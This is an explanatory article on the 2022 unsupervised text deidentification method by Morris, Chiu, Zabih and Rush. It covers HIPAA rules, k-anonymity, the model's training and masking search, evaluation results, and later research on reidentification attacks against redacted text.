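# Unsupervised Text Deidentification: the 2022 method of Morris, Chiu, Zabih and Rush

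## What the 2022 paper set out to fix

Text deidentification means changing a text so that readers can no longer tell whom it is about. It is needed in medicine, law and government, where documents that would be useful to researchers contain sensitive details about people. Reidentification is the reverse, working out whom a deidentified text is about. Most deidentification software is trained on documents in which people have marked the names, dates and addresses by hand.

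*Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (Morris, Chiu and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that needs no such marking. The method trains a model to recognise whom a document describes, then masks words until the model no longer ranks the right person near the top of its guesses. A mask is a placeholder that replaces a word and leaves its position visible. Any type of word can be masked if it helps the model identify the person.

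The authors, John X. Morris, Justin Chiu, Ramin Zabih and Alexander Rush, worked at Cornell University. Morris was then a doctoral student with funding from Weill Cornell Medicine, the university's medical school, and completed the doctorate in 2025, according to AI Engineer's conference biography *Jack Morris*.

### The list of identifiers in US health law

Most earlier systems follow a rule from US health law. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with patient information until it counts as deidentified. The US Department of Health and Human Services describes two ways to deidentify it. Under Expert Determination, someone with statistical expertise judges that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes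 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

The 18 kinds are lettered (A) to (R) in the regulation, *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the US government's online eCFR. Seventeen are fairly concrete, including names, places smaller than a state, all parts of a date except the year, ages over 89, telephone numbers, email addresses, Social Security numbers, medical record numbers, licence plates, fingerprints and full-face photographs. Some have exact thresholds. For example, a hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 inhabitants. Category (R) is open-ended and covers "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code".

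Software applies this list using named entity recognition, which finds stretches of text that belong to a fixed set of types, such as persons, places or organisations. People annotate documents to train a model, and a program then removes whatever the model tags in new documents. According to Morris and colleagues, these systems cover some of the 18 categories, ignore (R), and treat a text as no longer sensitive once the tagged words are gone.

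### What the list misses

Category (R) is a poor fit for a tagger because it covers any words that could identify the patient, whatever their type. HHS gives the example of a patient whose record lists the occupation "current President of State University". Occupation is not on the list, and in most records it identifies nobody because many people share the same one, but here it identifies the patient almost as well as a name would. Another HHS example is a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, which the press had reported.

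Free text makes the problem worse. The rule covers doctors' notes as well as database fields, and HHS warns that narratives about a patient's history or lifestyle may give enough context to identify the patient. Phrases in such notes are also often ambiguous. HHS would let a stand-alone "Newark, NJ" remain in a patient's intake notes, because it might be the patient's address, the location of an earlier clinic or the scene of a car accident.

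Such details are quasi-identifiers, which help to single out a person when combined, even though they do not name anyone. HHS cites estimates that the combination of date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code is unique for over half of US residents. With year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code, the share falls to about 0.04%. Safe Harbor therefore deals with the best-known quasi-identifiers by making dates and places coarser. It has no specific entry for the others that appear in prose, such as jobs, prizes, rare illnesses and family circumstances.

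Human annotation does not easily close this gap. Whether the word "fencer" identifies someone depends on which other words remain in the text and on how many of the people the text could describe are fencers. An annotator reading one document at a time can hardly judge this, and a model trained on the annotations cannot learn what they leave out.

The law does not require hospitals to find every such clue. HHS says that a hospital can know of published research on reidentification without having "actual knowledge" under the rule, and that it need not assume everyone who receives the data can apply those methods. A text can therefore satisfy Safe Harbor and still be vulnerable to a skilled attacker. HHS describes the remaining risk as very small but not zero. Morris and colleagues set a stricter goal than the law does, which was to produce text that a strong reidentification model cannot match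 to its subject.

### k-anonymity

For tables there is an established way to measure protection against combinations of details. A dataset has k-anonymity, a property that Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney described in 1998, if each record looks the same as at least k-1 others on its identifying details. HHS illustrates it with four invented patients, shown here before and after the change:

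| Age | Sex | ZIP code | Age as released | Sex as released | ZIP code as released | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Male | 00000 | Under 30 | withheld | 0000* | Diabetes |
| 21 | Female | 00001 | Under 30 | withheld | 0000* | Influenza |
| 36 | Male | 10000 | Over 30 | withheld | 1000* | Broken arm |
| 91 | Female | 10001 | Over 30 | withheld | 1000* | Acid reflux |

Every patient is unique in the original columns, but in the released columns the two patients under 30 look alike, and so do the two over 30, so k is 2. Someone who knows that a 21-year-old woman from ZIP code 00001 is in the table can no longer tell whether she has influenza or diabetes. HHS does not set a general value for k and lets it depend on who will receive the data.

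K-anonymity relies on columns, which a data manager can go through to decide which ones an outsider might know. Prose has no columns, and any word in it might be a quasi-identifier. Morris and colleagues therefore adopt a looser form of the idea, requiring that the true person be outside a model's top K guesses. In both forms, anonymity depends on who else is in the dataset. As they point out, the same document could need different redactions if the dataset contained different people.

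### The Wikibio data

To study the problem, Morris, Chiu, Zabih and Rush needed documents about known people, together with a profile of each person. A profile is a table of facts about one person, such as a patient's demographic record or the infobox at the side of a Wikipedia article. They took both from Wikibio, a dataset of 728,321 biographies from the English Wikipedia of September 2015. *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain* (Lebret, Grangier and Auli, 2016) introduced the dataset for teaching a model to write a biography's opening sentence from its infobox. The average infobox has about 20 fields and 53 words, and about a third of the words in an article's first sentence also occur in its infobox.

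*Table-to-Text* (2018), another paper on generating text from tables, reports that the data was split into 582,659 pairs for training, 72,831 for validation and 72,831 for testing. Morris and colleagues trained on the training pairs and tested only on documents from the test set. For each document, the model had to pick the right person from all 728,321 profiles, so a random guess would almost never succeed.

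Wikibio should otherwise be an easy case for deidentification. The language is plain, names are simple to find, and many of the identifying words also appear in the infobox, where a program can look them up. Morris and colleagues reasoned that simple techniques should work well on it, and tested whether they did.

### The motivating experiment

The experiment compares two simple redaction methods. "Named entity" redaction removes every word that an off-the-shelf tagger marks as a name. "Lexical" redaction removes every word of the document that also appears in the person's profile. Lexical redaction has an unusual advantage because it uses the same profile table that the attacker will try to match.

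An example that Lebret and colleagues made to build sentence templates also shows what lexical redaction leaves behind. Wikipedia introduces Frederick Parker-Rhodes as an English linguist, plant pathologist, computer scientist, mathematician, mystic and mycologist. Removing the words that also occur in the infobox deletes his name, his dates of birth and death, "plant" and "computer". The sentence still describes an English linguist, pathologist, scientist, mathematician, mystic and mycologist, and few people fit that description.

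Morris and his colleagues ran two reidentification methods against each redaction. The simpler one is BM25, a standard formula that search engines use to rank results. The document serves as the search query, and the profiles are the pages to search. BM25 adds up a score for each word that the document and a profile share, giving more weight to rare words. It measures rarity by inverse document frequency (IDF), which in its basic form is log(N/n), where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. With base-10 logarithms and 728,321 texts, a word that occurs in all of them has an IDF of 0, and a word that occurs in only seven has an IDF of about 5. BM25 also limits the benefit of repeating a word and corrects for the length of the profile. It ignores word order and meaning, so it treats "mycologist" and "mycology" as different words.

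The other method is the paper's neural model. It converts the document and every profile into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text or a table, and ranks the profiles by how well their embeddings match the document's. A document and a profile can match without sharing any words.

Morris and colleagues report the following percentages of documents reidentified:

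| | Untouched text | Named entities removed | Words shared with the profile removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.9 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Neural model | 99.6 | 79.7 | 31.9 |

The 0.0% from BM25 is not evidence that the text is anonymous, because it follows from the design of the test. Lexical redaction removes exactly the words that BM25 counts, so the right profile scores zero, while other profiles may still share a word or two with the text. Anyone who checked the redactions with BM25 alone would still conclude that both of them work.

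The neural model identifies the right person in four out of five documents that contain no tagged names, and in almost a third of those that have lost every word they shared with the profile. In the second case, with no shared words left to match, it must rely on what the remaining words imply about the entries in the table, as "mycologist" implies an interest in fungi. These results are the paper's main evidence that quasi-identifiers are common even in simple biographies, and that neither a list of entity types nor a copy of the profile is enough to find them.

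The 79.7% is not a failure rate for Safe Harbor, because the tagger removed different information. It recognised persons, organisations, locations and miscellaneous names, but not dates, so a full date of birth could stay in the text where Safe Harbor would have cut it to the year. It also removed the names of states and countries, which Safe Harbor allows. The objection applies less to the lexical result, because the lexical method removes any date that appears in the infobox.

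Part of the 31.9% may also reflect how Wikipedia articles are written. Morris and his colleagues acknowledge that biographies within a category tend to follow a similar template, so a model could narrow down the candidates from the article's structure. Masks preserve some of that structure, including the number of words removed. Hospital notes might offer fewer structural clues, or different ones.

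The paper reports the experiment inconsistently in two ways. The table for the motivating experiment gives the share of words masked as 24% for named entity redaction and 28% for lexical redaction, while the main results table gives 27.3% and 32.1%. The text describing the experiment also gives 32% for lexical redaction, which matches the main results table. That table also repeats the neural model's three reidentification rates but attributes them to an ensemble, a group of models that counts as correct if any one of them is, so it is unclear whether one model achieved these rates alone. Neither inconsistency changes the contrast with BM25, but the first affects any comparison of how much text each method masks.

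Removing still more words would lower the reidentification rate, but a redactor guided only by names and shared words would have to delete a good deal of harmless text to catch the remaining revealing words. Some of the comparison methods that Morris and his colleagues test use IDF to mask the rarest words first. This can miss revealing words such as "she", which is one of the most common words in English but can still rule out a large share of the candidates. In their own method, they measure how much a word gives away by masking it and seeing how far the reidentification model's confidence in the right person falls.

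## Training the reidentification model and choosing which words to mask

The method chooses which words to mask using a model that can compare the true person with every other candidate, even when much of the text is missing. The model must be fast because the search tries many slightly different versions of each document. Morris and colleagues built it from two neural networks and trained them on randomly masked biographies.

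### The bi-encoder

The document encoder f turns a masked document into an embedding, and the profile encoder g turns a profile into an embedding of the same length. Together, these two networks form a bi-encoder, which processes the document and the profile separately and combines them only in the final score. That score is the dot product of the two embeddings, computed by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results.

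Let x be the document, y a person, and z a list with a 1 for every masked word and a 0 for every visible one. The model's probability that the document describes y is

p(y | x, z) = exp(f(x, z) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x, z) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all profiles y′. This formula, known as softmax, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A lead of one point in score makes a person about 2.7 times as probable as a rival.

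The design comes from research on question answering. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues used it in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) to find answers among 21 million Wikipedia passages. They note that a network that processes the question and passage together could match them more precisely. But encoding the two separately lets a program compute all the passage embeddings in advance.

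The same saving matters even more for deidentification. The 728,321 profiles in Wikibio stay the same while the search masks words, so the model computes their embeddings only once. Each new version of a document then requires one pass through the document encoder, plus the dot products, which take little compute. A network that read the document and profile together would need 728,321 passes for every version.

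Both encoders start from models that other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. For documents, Morris and colleagues tried RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and PMLM, which was trained to handle heavily masked text. Each has 125 million parameters. For profiles, they tried RoBERTa again, with the table written out as a line of text, and TAPAS, a 111-million-parameter model designed for tables. They trained all four combinations and used PMLM with TAPAS as the default for masking.

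Every encoder reads at most 128 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a profile is longer, the program drops columns until it fits. Facts in the dropped columns cannot affect the match. Neither can text past the document encoder's limit, so the search cannot detect identifying words in that text.

### Training on randomly masked text

A model trained only on complete biographies would be unreliable once the search had masked a few words, so Morris and colleagues masked the training documents at random. For a document of N words, they drew a number between 0 and N, with every number equally likely, and masked that many words at random positions. On average, this masked half the words. They drew a new mask for each document on each epoch, or pass through the training data.

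The usual practice was to mask a fixed share of the text. BERT, which popularized this kind of training, masks 15%, so it is never trained on documents that have lost most of their words. The uniform draw of the masking rate comes from *Probabilistically Masked Language Model Capable of Autoregressive Generation in Arbitrary Word Order* (Liao, Jiang and Liu, 2020), which introduced PMLM. Liao and colleagues trained PMLM and a version of BERT on the same data and had both predict the words of Wikipedia articles in random order. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the correct words better, was 21.3 for the version of PMLM that Morris and colleagues later used and 25.5 for BERT.

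Random masking also has a mathematical justification. The probability of a person given the document alone is an average over all possible masks, p(y | x) = E[p(y | x, z)]. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log p(y | x) ≥ E[log p(y | x, z)].

Training raises the right-hand side, which a program can estimate by sampling one mask per document. Suppose two masks are equally likely, and the model gives the correct person probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The left-hand side is then log 0.5, or −0.69, while the right-hand side is −1.20. The right-hand side gives more weight to the bad case, so it favours a model that does reasonably well under every mask over one that does very well under some and fails under others.

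### Comparing each document with every profile

The sum in the softmax formula includes every profile, so training takes a lot of computation. Any change to the profile encoder makes all the profile embeddings outdated, and recomputing them takes hundreds of thousands of passes. Karpukhin and colleagues avoided this computation by training on small batches. In a batch of 128 questions, the model learns to score the right passage above those for the other 127 questions, and above some misleading passages that BM25 ranks highly.

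Morris and colleagues kept the full comparison but do not explain why. One possible reason is that the model has to tell apart people as similar as two fencers from the same country, and a random batch of 128 biographies would rarely contain such a pair.

To make the full comparison computationally practical, Morris et al. trained the encoders in turn. They first held all the profile embeddings fixed and trained the document encoder for an epoch. In the next epoch, they trained the profile encoder to pick the right document for each profile, using unmasked documents, and then recomputed the profile embeddings. This is a form of coordinate ascent, which improves one set of parameters while holding the others fixed.

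The profile encoder needs only five epochs, all within the first ten. After that it starts to overfit, learning details of the training profiles that don't carry over to new people. The document encoder learns more slowly because half of its input is missing on average, so it gets the remaining epochs, up to a total of sixty. Training one model took about two days on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card.

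They also used label smoothing. Ordinary training sets a target probability of 1 for the right profile and 0 for all others. With smoothing set to 0.1, the target for the right profile is about 0.9, and the rest is spread evenly over all the profiles. This discourages the model from giving the right person a probability so close to 1 that masking a single word may hardly change it, which would leave the search little basis for choosing which word to mask.

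### What each part adds

Morris and colleagues tested the parts by adding them one at a time to a baseline, a pretrained model fine-tuned directly for reidentification. They used RoBERTa for documents and TAPAS for profiles, with a tenth of the training data and profiles. The table gives the percentage of documents that the model matched to the right person.

| Model | Full text | 30% of words masked |
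|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.9 | 10.6 |
| Random masking in training | 55.4 | 20.5 |
| Masking weighted by IDF (word rarity) | 48.6 | 20.2 |
| Label smoothing | 56.3 | 10.8 |
| Embeddings of 3,072 numbers instead of 768 | 61.8 | 22.2 |
| Training the profile encoder as well | 98.1 | 14.0 |
| Combined (without IDF weighting) | 96.4 | 38.3 |

Training the profile encoder adds 45 percentage points on full text but only 3.4 on masked text, where random masking and larger embeddings each add about 10 points or more. Morris and colleagues write that training the profile encoder has by far the largest effect, but this is true only for full text. Label smoothing adds almost nothing on masked text, at least by itself.

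The masked column matters more for deidentification because the search works on masked text from its first step. The combined model scores best in that column by a wide margin, and on full text it scores less than two points below profile-encoder training alone. Weighting the masks by word rarity made the model worse on full text without helping on masked text, so the final model does not use it.

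### Searching for the smallest mask

The aim of the search is to mask as few words as possible while keeping the true person, written ŷ, out of the model's top K guesses:

minimise |z|, subject to ŷ not being among the K people with the highest p(y | x, z).

Here |z| is the number of masked words. A document of N words has 2^N possible masks, or about 10^30 for 100 words, so trying every one is infeasible.

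An efficient exact method is also unlikely. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied the closely related problem of whether changing at most k yes-or-no inputs can flip a neural network's decision. In deidentification, the inputs are the masks and the decision is whether the true person is in the top K. They proved the problem NP-complete for ordinary multilayer networks. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a time that grows moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The proof concerns the worst case, so some documents may still be easy.

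Morris and colleagues settle for a greedy search, which takes the best single step each time:

1. Start with the document, the identity of the true person and no masks.
2. Try masking each visible word in turn, keeping the masks already chosen, and compute the true person's probability each time.
3. Keep the mask that gives the lowest probability.
4. Rank all the profiles. If the true person is outside the top K, stop and return the masked document. Otherwise go back to step 2.

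The search never removes a mask, so an early mask stays in the document even if later ones make it unnecessary. The search can also undervalue clues that repeat each other. If a biography contains both "she" and "women's", masking only one leaves the person's sex clear, so neither seems important until the other is masked. Also, step 3 uses probability while step 4 uses rank, and the mask that lowers the probability most does not always move the person furthest down the ranking.

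### The cost of the search

The first round takes N passes through the document encoder, the second takes N − 1, and so on, so choosing m masks takes mN − m(m − 1)/2 passes. For a 100-word text, that is 1,395 passes for 15 masks and 3,220 for 40. Many documents are probably shorter. Lebret and colleagues report that the opening sentence of a Wikibio article averages 26 tokens, although Morris and colleagues use the longer introductory text.

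To save time, the search skips stopwords, very common words such as "the". If 40 of the 100 words were stopwords, choosing 15 masks would take 795 passes instead of 1,395. The paper is not entirely consistent on this, because its examples include masks over "an" and "She", which are on standard stopword lists.

This kind of search was familiar from work on adversarial examples, which are small changes to a text that make a model give the wrong answer. Morris and colleagues used the search code from TextAttack, a software library for generating such examples. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, had compared the methods in that library by replacing words with similar ones until a classifier failed. In one of their tests, on Yelp reviews, the results were as follows:

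| Search method | Successful attacks (%) | Average model queries |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the words once, then change them in that order | 33.2 | 187 |
| Greedy search | 39.5 | 810 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7 | 5,546 |

Beam search keeps several partly masked texts at each step, where greedy search keeps one, so it can recover from a poor early choice. On the biographies it helped little. With K = 1, a beam search of width 4 masked 14.96% of words and greedy search masked 15.46%, but greedy search was 3.39 times faster. The reidentification rates afterwards were nearly the same, at 78.1% and 78.9%. Ranking the words only once would be faster than either, but it would miss changes in a word's importance as other words are masked. Morris and colleagues do not report trying it.

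*Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models* (2024) describes a loop similar to the 2022 search. One evaluator judges how well the text hides the person, another judges whether it is still useful for its intended task, and an optimizer edits the text in response to both. The 2022 search doesn't check usefulness and instead tries to keep the number of masks low.

### An invented example

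Suppose there are only four profiles, and the text mentions the person's name, birthplace and occupation. The model gives the true person a score of 6 and the other three people scores of 4, 3 and 1. The softmax formula converts these scores into a probability of 0.84 for the true person.

The search tries each word separately. Masking the birthplace would cut the true person's score to 5.5, masking the occupation to 5, and masking the name to 4.5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.76, 0.66 and 0.54, so the search masks the name. In the second round, masking the occupation cuts the score to 3.5.

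| Person | Score at the start | Probability | Score, name masked | Probability | Score, name and occupation masked | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True person | 6 | 0.84 | 4.5 | 0.54 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Person B | 4 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.49 |
| Person C | 3 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Person D | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

For simplicity, this example keeps the other three people's scores fixed. In the real model, each mask changes the document's embedding and therefore everyone's score.

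With K = 1, the search stops after the second mask because Person B now ranks first, so the birthplace stays in the text. With K = 2, the search would continue because the true person is still in second place and has to fall below Person C's score of 3. A higher K therefore usually means more masks.

### How the rule differs from k-anonymity

The K in this rule resembles the k in k-anonymity, but it offers weaker protection. Anyone can check a released table for k-anonymity by counting rows. If two patients have the same values in the identifying columns, no software can use those columns to tell them apart.

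The rule of Morris and colleagues concerns a person's rank in one model. In the invented example, the masked text is not identical to anyone else's and Person B leads by only half a point, so a different model might rank the true person first again. This happened often at K = 1 in the beam search comparison, where reidentification rates were nearly 80%. Those identifications must have come from other models, because the model that guided the masking no longer ranked the right person first.

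The stopping point may help an attacker identify the person. The search ends as soon as the true person leaves the top K, so that person will often rank just below the cutoff. An attacker who had the same model and knew K could start by guessing the person ranked K + 1, which would be correct in the example. The paper's test would not detect this attack, because it counts a document as reidentified only when a model ranks the right profile first.

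Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, describes a related property called k-map that is closer to what Morris and colleagues do. It requires each released record to match at least k people in outside data. Sweeney considered this very hard for a data holder to check, because the holder cannot know everything outsiders have, and so imposed the requirement on the released table itself. Morris and colleagues make the check possible by treating their collection of profiles as the outside data. Their result therefore depends on how complete the profiles are, and a fact missing from a person's profile may go unnoticed even if an attacker knows it.

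Zheng, Das and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of k to text without ranking a fixed set of profiles. In *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for Privacy Risk Estimation*, they define k as the number of people in the world who fit the details in a text. Their system uses a language model to estimate how common each detail is, accounting for details that tend to occur together, and multiplies the resulting share by the size of the population. About 73% of its estimates were within a factor of five of human annotators' values. The method needs no database of profiles, but it only estimates k and does not guarantee it.

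Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, stay closer to the original k-anonymity by counting the documents that share a phrase. They want to stop people from tracing a deidentified text back to the original document. They index every phrase of up to eight words in a collection and look for phrases, or combinations of up to three phrases, that occur in fewer than k documents. A language model then rewrites those phrases until none remain. Few long phrases pass this test. In 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, 93% of the index entries for eight-word phrases pointed to a single case. Anyone with the collection can verify the result without a trained model, but the rule only blocks searches for exact wording. Lison and Anderson found that comparing the meaning of texts could still link a rewritten document to its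 original.

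## Testing whether the redacted text is still identifiable

NN DeID, the paper's deidentification method, masks a document until the model that guides the masking can no longer identify the person described, so Morris and colleagues used other models to judge the results.

### The ensemble test

The method used PMLM with TAPAS, the default of the four encoder pairings, to choose which words to mask. The test uses an ensemble of the other three pairings and a word-matching search. A document fails if any one of them ranks the right profile first. Word matching adds little to the test.

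Morris and colleagues adapted this test from the Hide-and-Seek Privacy Challenge, a 2020 competition between methods for hiding patients' identities in clinical data and methods for uncovering them. They had also tried human readers in preliminary experiments, but the readers could hardly identify anyone even when only a few words were missing. Almost any redaction would have passed a test with human readers, so it could not have shown which redaction method was better.

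The three neural models in the ensemble are similar to the model used to choose the masks. All four were trained on the same biographies with the same random masking, and only one of the three, which uses RoBERTa for both documents and profiles, shares no encoder type with the masking model. The ensemble can show whether a redaction also works against similar models, but it provides weaker evidence about other kinds of attackers.

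The paper measures usefulness by the share of words masked and by information loss, the percentage by which the compressed text shrinks after redaction. Compression software stores predictable text in very little space, so masking a rare word usually increases information loss more than masking a common one. Neither measure shows whether a researcher could still use the text for a particular purpose, which Morris and colleagues left to future work.

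### Results on 1,000 documents

The main comparison is with two baselines that mask the rarest words first, as measured by IDF. The profile-aware baseline begins by masking every word that also appears in the person's profile. Morris and colleagues varied K for NN DeID and the rarity cutoff for the baselines, and reported results at three levels of reidentification, using sets of 1,000 documents:

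| Target | Method | Reidentified (%) | Words masked (%) | Information loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Named entities removed | 79.7 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| None | Words shared with profile removed | 31.9 | 32.1 | 20.8 |
| Under 25% | IDF | 24.2 | 58.5 | 66.3 |
| Under 25% | Profile-aware IDF | 21.2 | 29.6 | 29.0 |
| Under 25% | NN DeID | 22.8 | 24.2 | 20.2 |
| Under 5% | IDF | 3.8 | 71.4 | 78.6 |
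| Under 5% | Profile-aware IDF | 5.0 | 67.3 | 70.4 |
| Under 5% | NN DeID | 4.4 | 35.9 | 29.5 |
| Under 1% | IDF | 0.0 | 82.2 | 81.1 |
| Under 1% | Profile-aware IDF | 0.1 | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| Under 1% | NN DeID | 0.0 | 43.5 | 40.0 |

NN DeID masks slightly fewer words than named entity redaction, but its reidentification rate is 22.8%, compared with 79.7%. Its advantage over the profile-aware baseline starts small but grows quickly as the target reidentification rate falls. To reach a rate of about 5%, NN DeID masks 35.9% of words and the baseline masks 67.3%. At the strictest level, NN DeID masks 43.5% and the baseline 74.7%.

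Some of this gap may come from the stopping rule rather than from a better choice of words. NN DeID stops separately for each document, as soon as the true person leaves the top K. The baselines apply one rarity cutoff to every document, so protecting people who are still easy to identify means masking more words than necessary in other documents. Morris and colleagues do not report a baseline that masks rare words but stops document by document, which would separate the two effects.

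The profile-aware baseline's 29.6% at the first level is lower than the 32.1% for masking only the shared words, even though the baseline masks all of those words and more. The paper gives inconsistent figures for that redaction, which may explain the discrepancy. It is too small to affect the results at the two stricter levels.

The 0.0% for NN DeID means the ensemble identified nobody in 1,000 documents. If the true rate were 0.3%, a sample of that size would still contain no identifications about 5% of the time. The result is therefore compatible with any rate up to roughly 0.3%, or about 200 people in the full test set of 72,831 biographies. This limit applies only to identification by this ensemble.

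### What the method masks

Most of the words NN DeID masks are names, dates and places, as with other methods. But at a similar level of masking, it masks fewer nouns, proper nouns and numbers than the profile-aware baseline, and more adjectives and pronouns.

In one biography of a musician, the method masked "American" and the "an" before it. If "an" were still visible, a reader could infer that the hidden word starts with a vowel sound, which fits "American" or "English" but not "British" or "Canadian". A named entity tagger or a rule that masks rare words would leave "an" in place.

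Another biography describes Tim Tolkien, an English sculptor. The search masked "English" immediately, but the text still mentioned Cradley Heath, a place in the West Midlands. The place implies his nationality even though the profile does not state the connection. Once the search had masked "Cradley Heath", the model's top guess changed to Nesbert Mukomberanwa, a sculptor from Zimbabwe. A tagger would probably have removed this place name too, along with every other place in the document, whereas NN DeID removes a place only if that helps hide the person.

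### Where the protection fails

Redactions made with a low K often work only against the masking model. With K = 1, the RoBERTa–RoBERTa version still identified 60.5% of the people whom the masking model no longer ranked first. The comparison of search methods, also at K = 1, gives an identification rate of 78.9%, about the same as for named entity redaction. That rate may be for the whole ensemble, which succeeds if any one of its models identifies the person, but the paper does not specify this.

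Morris and colleagues present the 60.5% as evidence that their test models are diverse. It also means that users cannot treat K as a level of protection. Even with K = 8, the RoBERTa–TAPAS version ranked the right person first in some cases. A data holder would have to choose K by testing the output on other models, and would need a larger margin if the real attacker might have a better model.

The word counts and punctuation left visible by masking can also identify a person. Morris and colleagues randomly masked at least 95% of the words in some documents and found examples that the ensemble could still match to the right person. They also describe a hockey player whose team name is masked. By their count, 11 of the 32 teams in the National Hockey League have three-word names, so three masks in a row would rule out most of the league. They suggest deleting words entirely or merging neighbouring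 masks into one, but did not test either.

The method can miss facts that are absent from the profiles. The ensemble can miss them too, because its models search the same infoboxes, so even a perfect score would not show whether such facts remain in the text. Using the method elsewhere therefore means collecting as much information about each person as possible. Morris and colleagues expect this to be easier in medicine, where hospitals already have a lot of information about their patients.

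RoBERTa and TAPAS were both pretrained on Wikipedia, so they might have memorized facts about the people in the test. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because these articles were a small part of the pretraining data and the models identified 0% of the test documents before training on the reidentification task. The second argument is weak because encoders generally need training on matched documents and profiles before their embeddings are comparable, so a model could score 0% and still contain memorized facts. Such facts would help both the model that chooses the masks and the models that test them, so their net effect on the results is hard to predict.

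A more serious gap is that none of the test models were trained on text redacted by NN DeID. They were trained on randomly masked text, but NN DeID masks the most revealing words, so the position of a mask is informative. For example, a mask just before an occupation probably hides a nationality. An attacker could run the public code on other biographies, keep the original identities and train a model on the redacted text. This model might do better than the ensemble, but "Unsupervised Text Deidentification" does not measure the difference. In Morris's later audit of hospital notes, the attacker's model was retrained on redacted text.

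### Attackers who know the stopping rule

The method masks no more than it needs to, which an attacker might also exploit. Researchers have studied this weakness in tables since 2007, when Wong, Fu and colleagues showed in *Minimality Attack in Privacy Preserving Data Publishing* how someone who knows the anonymization program can work out what it was meant to hide.

In their example, a hospital wants to publish a table in which no more than half of any group of matching patients have HIV. Two patients, Andre and Kim, share one set of quasi-identifiers, and five others share another. The hospital merges the two groups and publishes seven records with matching quasi-identifiers, two of them with HIV. An attacker who has a voter list knows the original group sizes. The original groups would have met the limit if both HIV cases were among the five, or if each group had one. The hospital needed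 to merge the groups only if both cases were in the group of two, so Andre and Kim must have HIV.

This attack reveals a sensitive fact but does not break k-anonymity. Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, showed that k-anonymity can leak information in the same way. Suppose a program hides whether two people are old so that their records match. If both or neither were old, it would have no reason to hide this, so exactly one must be old. Cohen proved that attackers can recover hidden details from any k-anonymous table made by a program that replaces values with categories no broader than k-anonymity requires.

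These proofs concern tables, but similar reasoning applies to NN DeID. An attacker who has the masking model and knows K can discard the K candidates the model ranks highest and start with the next one. With K = 8, this removes only eight of 728,321 candidates, but the attacker would otherwise have tried those eight first. The attacker could also fill the masks with facts from a candidate's profile and rerun the search. If the search masked the same positions, that candidate would become more likely. Morris and colleagues did not test either attack.

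Keeping K secret would be an unreliable defence. *Transparent Anonymization* (2010) argues that a method should protect people even from someone who knows exactly how it works, and that blocking minimality attacks alone is not enough. Masking a random number of extra words after the search would make the cutoff less informative, but would also hide more of the text.

### Later attacks on redacted text

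Newer attacks use language models, document collections and web searches instead of a fixed set of profiles. None of the following studies tested these attacks on text produced by NN DeID, so their figures show how well the attacks work on redacted text in general.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tried to recover the masked words themselves. Their system searches a document collection for passages related to the redacted text, gives the most relevant ones to a language model, and has the model fill in one mask at a time. They tested it on 298 Wikipedia biographies from which a tagger had removed all named entities, dates and numbers. The table shows the percentage of masked phrases that the system recovered exactly, using one retrieved passage per mask:

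| Documents available to the attacker | All phrases | Names of people | Nationalities, religions and political groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 0.8 | 18.1 |
| Wikipedia without biographies | 7.6 | 1.8 | 22.1 |
| All of Wikipedia except the original biography | 9.6 | 2.5 | 26.9 |
| All of Wikipedia | 80.1 | 74.5 | 90.9 |

The jump in the last row is unsurprising, because the attacker then has the original text and mainly needs to find it. The last column is more relevant to quasi-identifiers. Even with no documents to search, the model recovered almost a fifth of these phrases from context. NN DeID is also meant to mask such context, but only as far as its own model can use it.

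Charpentier and Lison tested whether their system could identify people, as well as recover masked phrases, only on court rulings and synthetic clinical notes. For the rulings, it ranked the right name first out of 127 in 5.5% of cases using the masked text alone, and in 37.0% after filling in the masks with the original rulings available. In a follow-up on the same rulings, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) combined guesses from several runs of a model that reasons before answering. Without the original rulings, this recovered 15.3% of masked phrases, compared with 10.5% to 12.1% for single runs of a similar model without reasoning.

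Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, measured how many people in the United States fit the details that an attacker can still infer after redaction. They used census records to generate texts about invented people, ran 12 anonymization tools on them, and had GPT-4.1 guess the hidden details. The attack succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or if the correct guesses fitted fewer than five people. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded for 44% of texts that stated the details plainly and 69% of those that wrote them in unusual ways. When the texts only implied the details, it succeeded for 28%, only slightly below the 32% for unredacted text.

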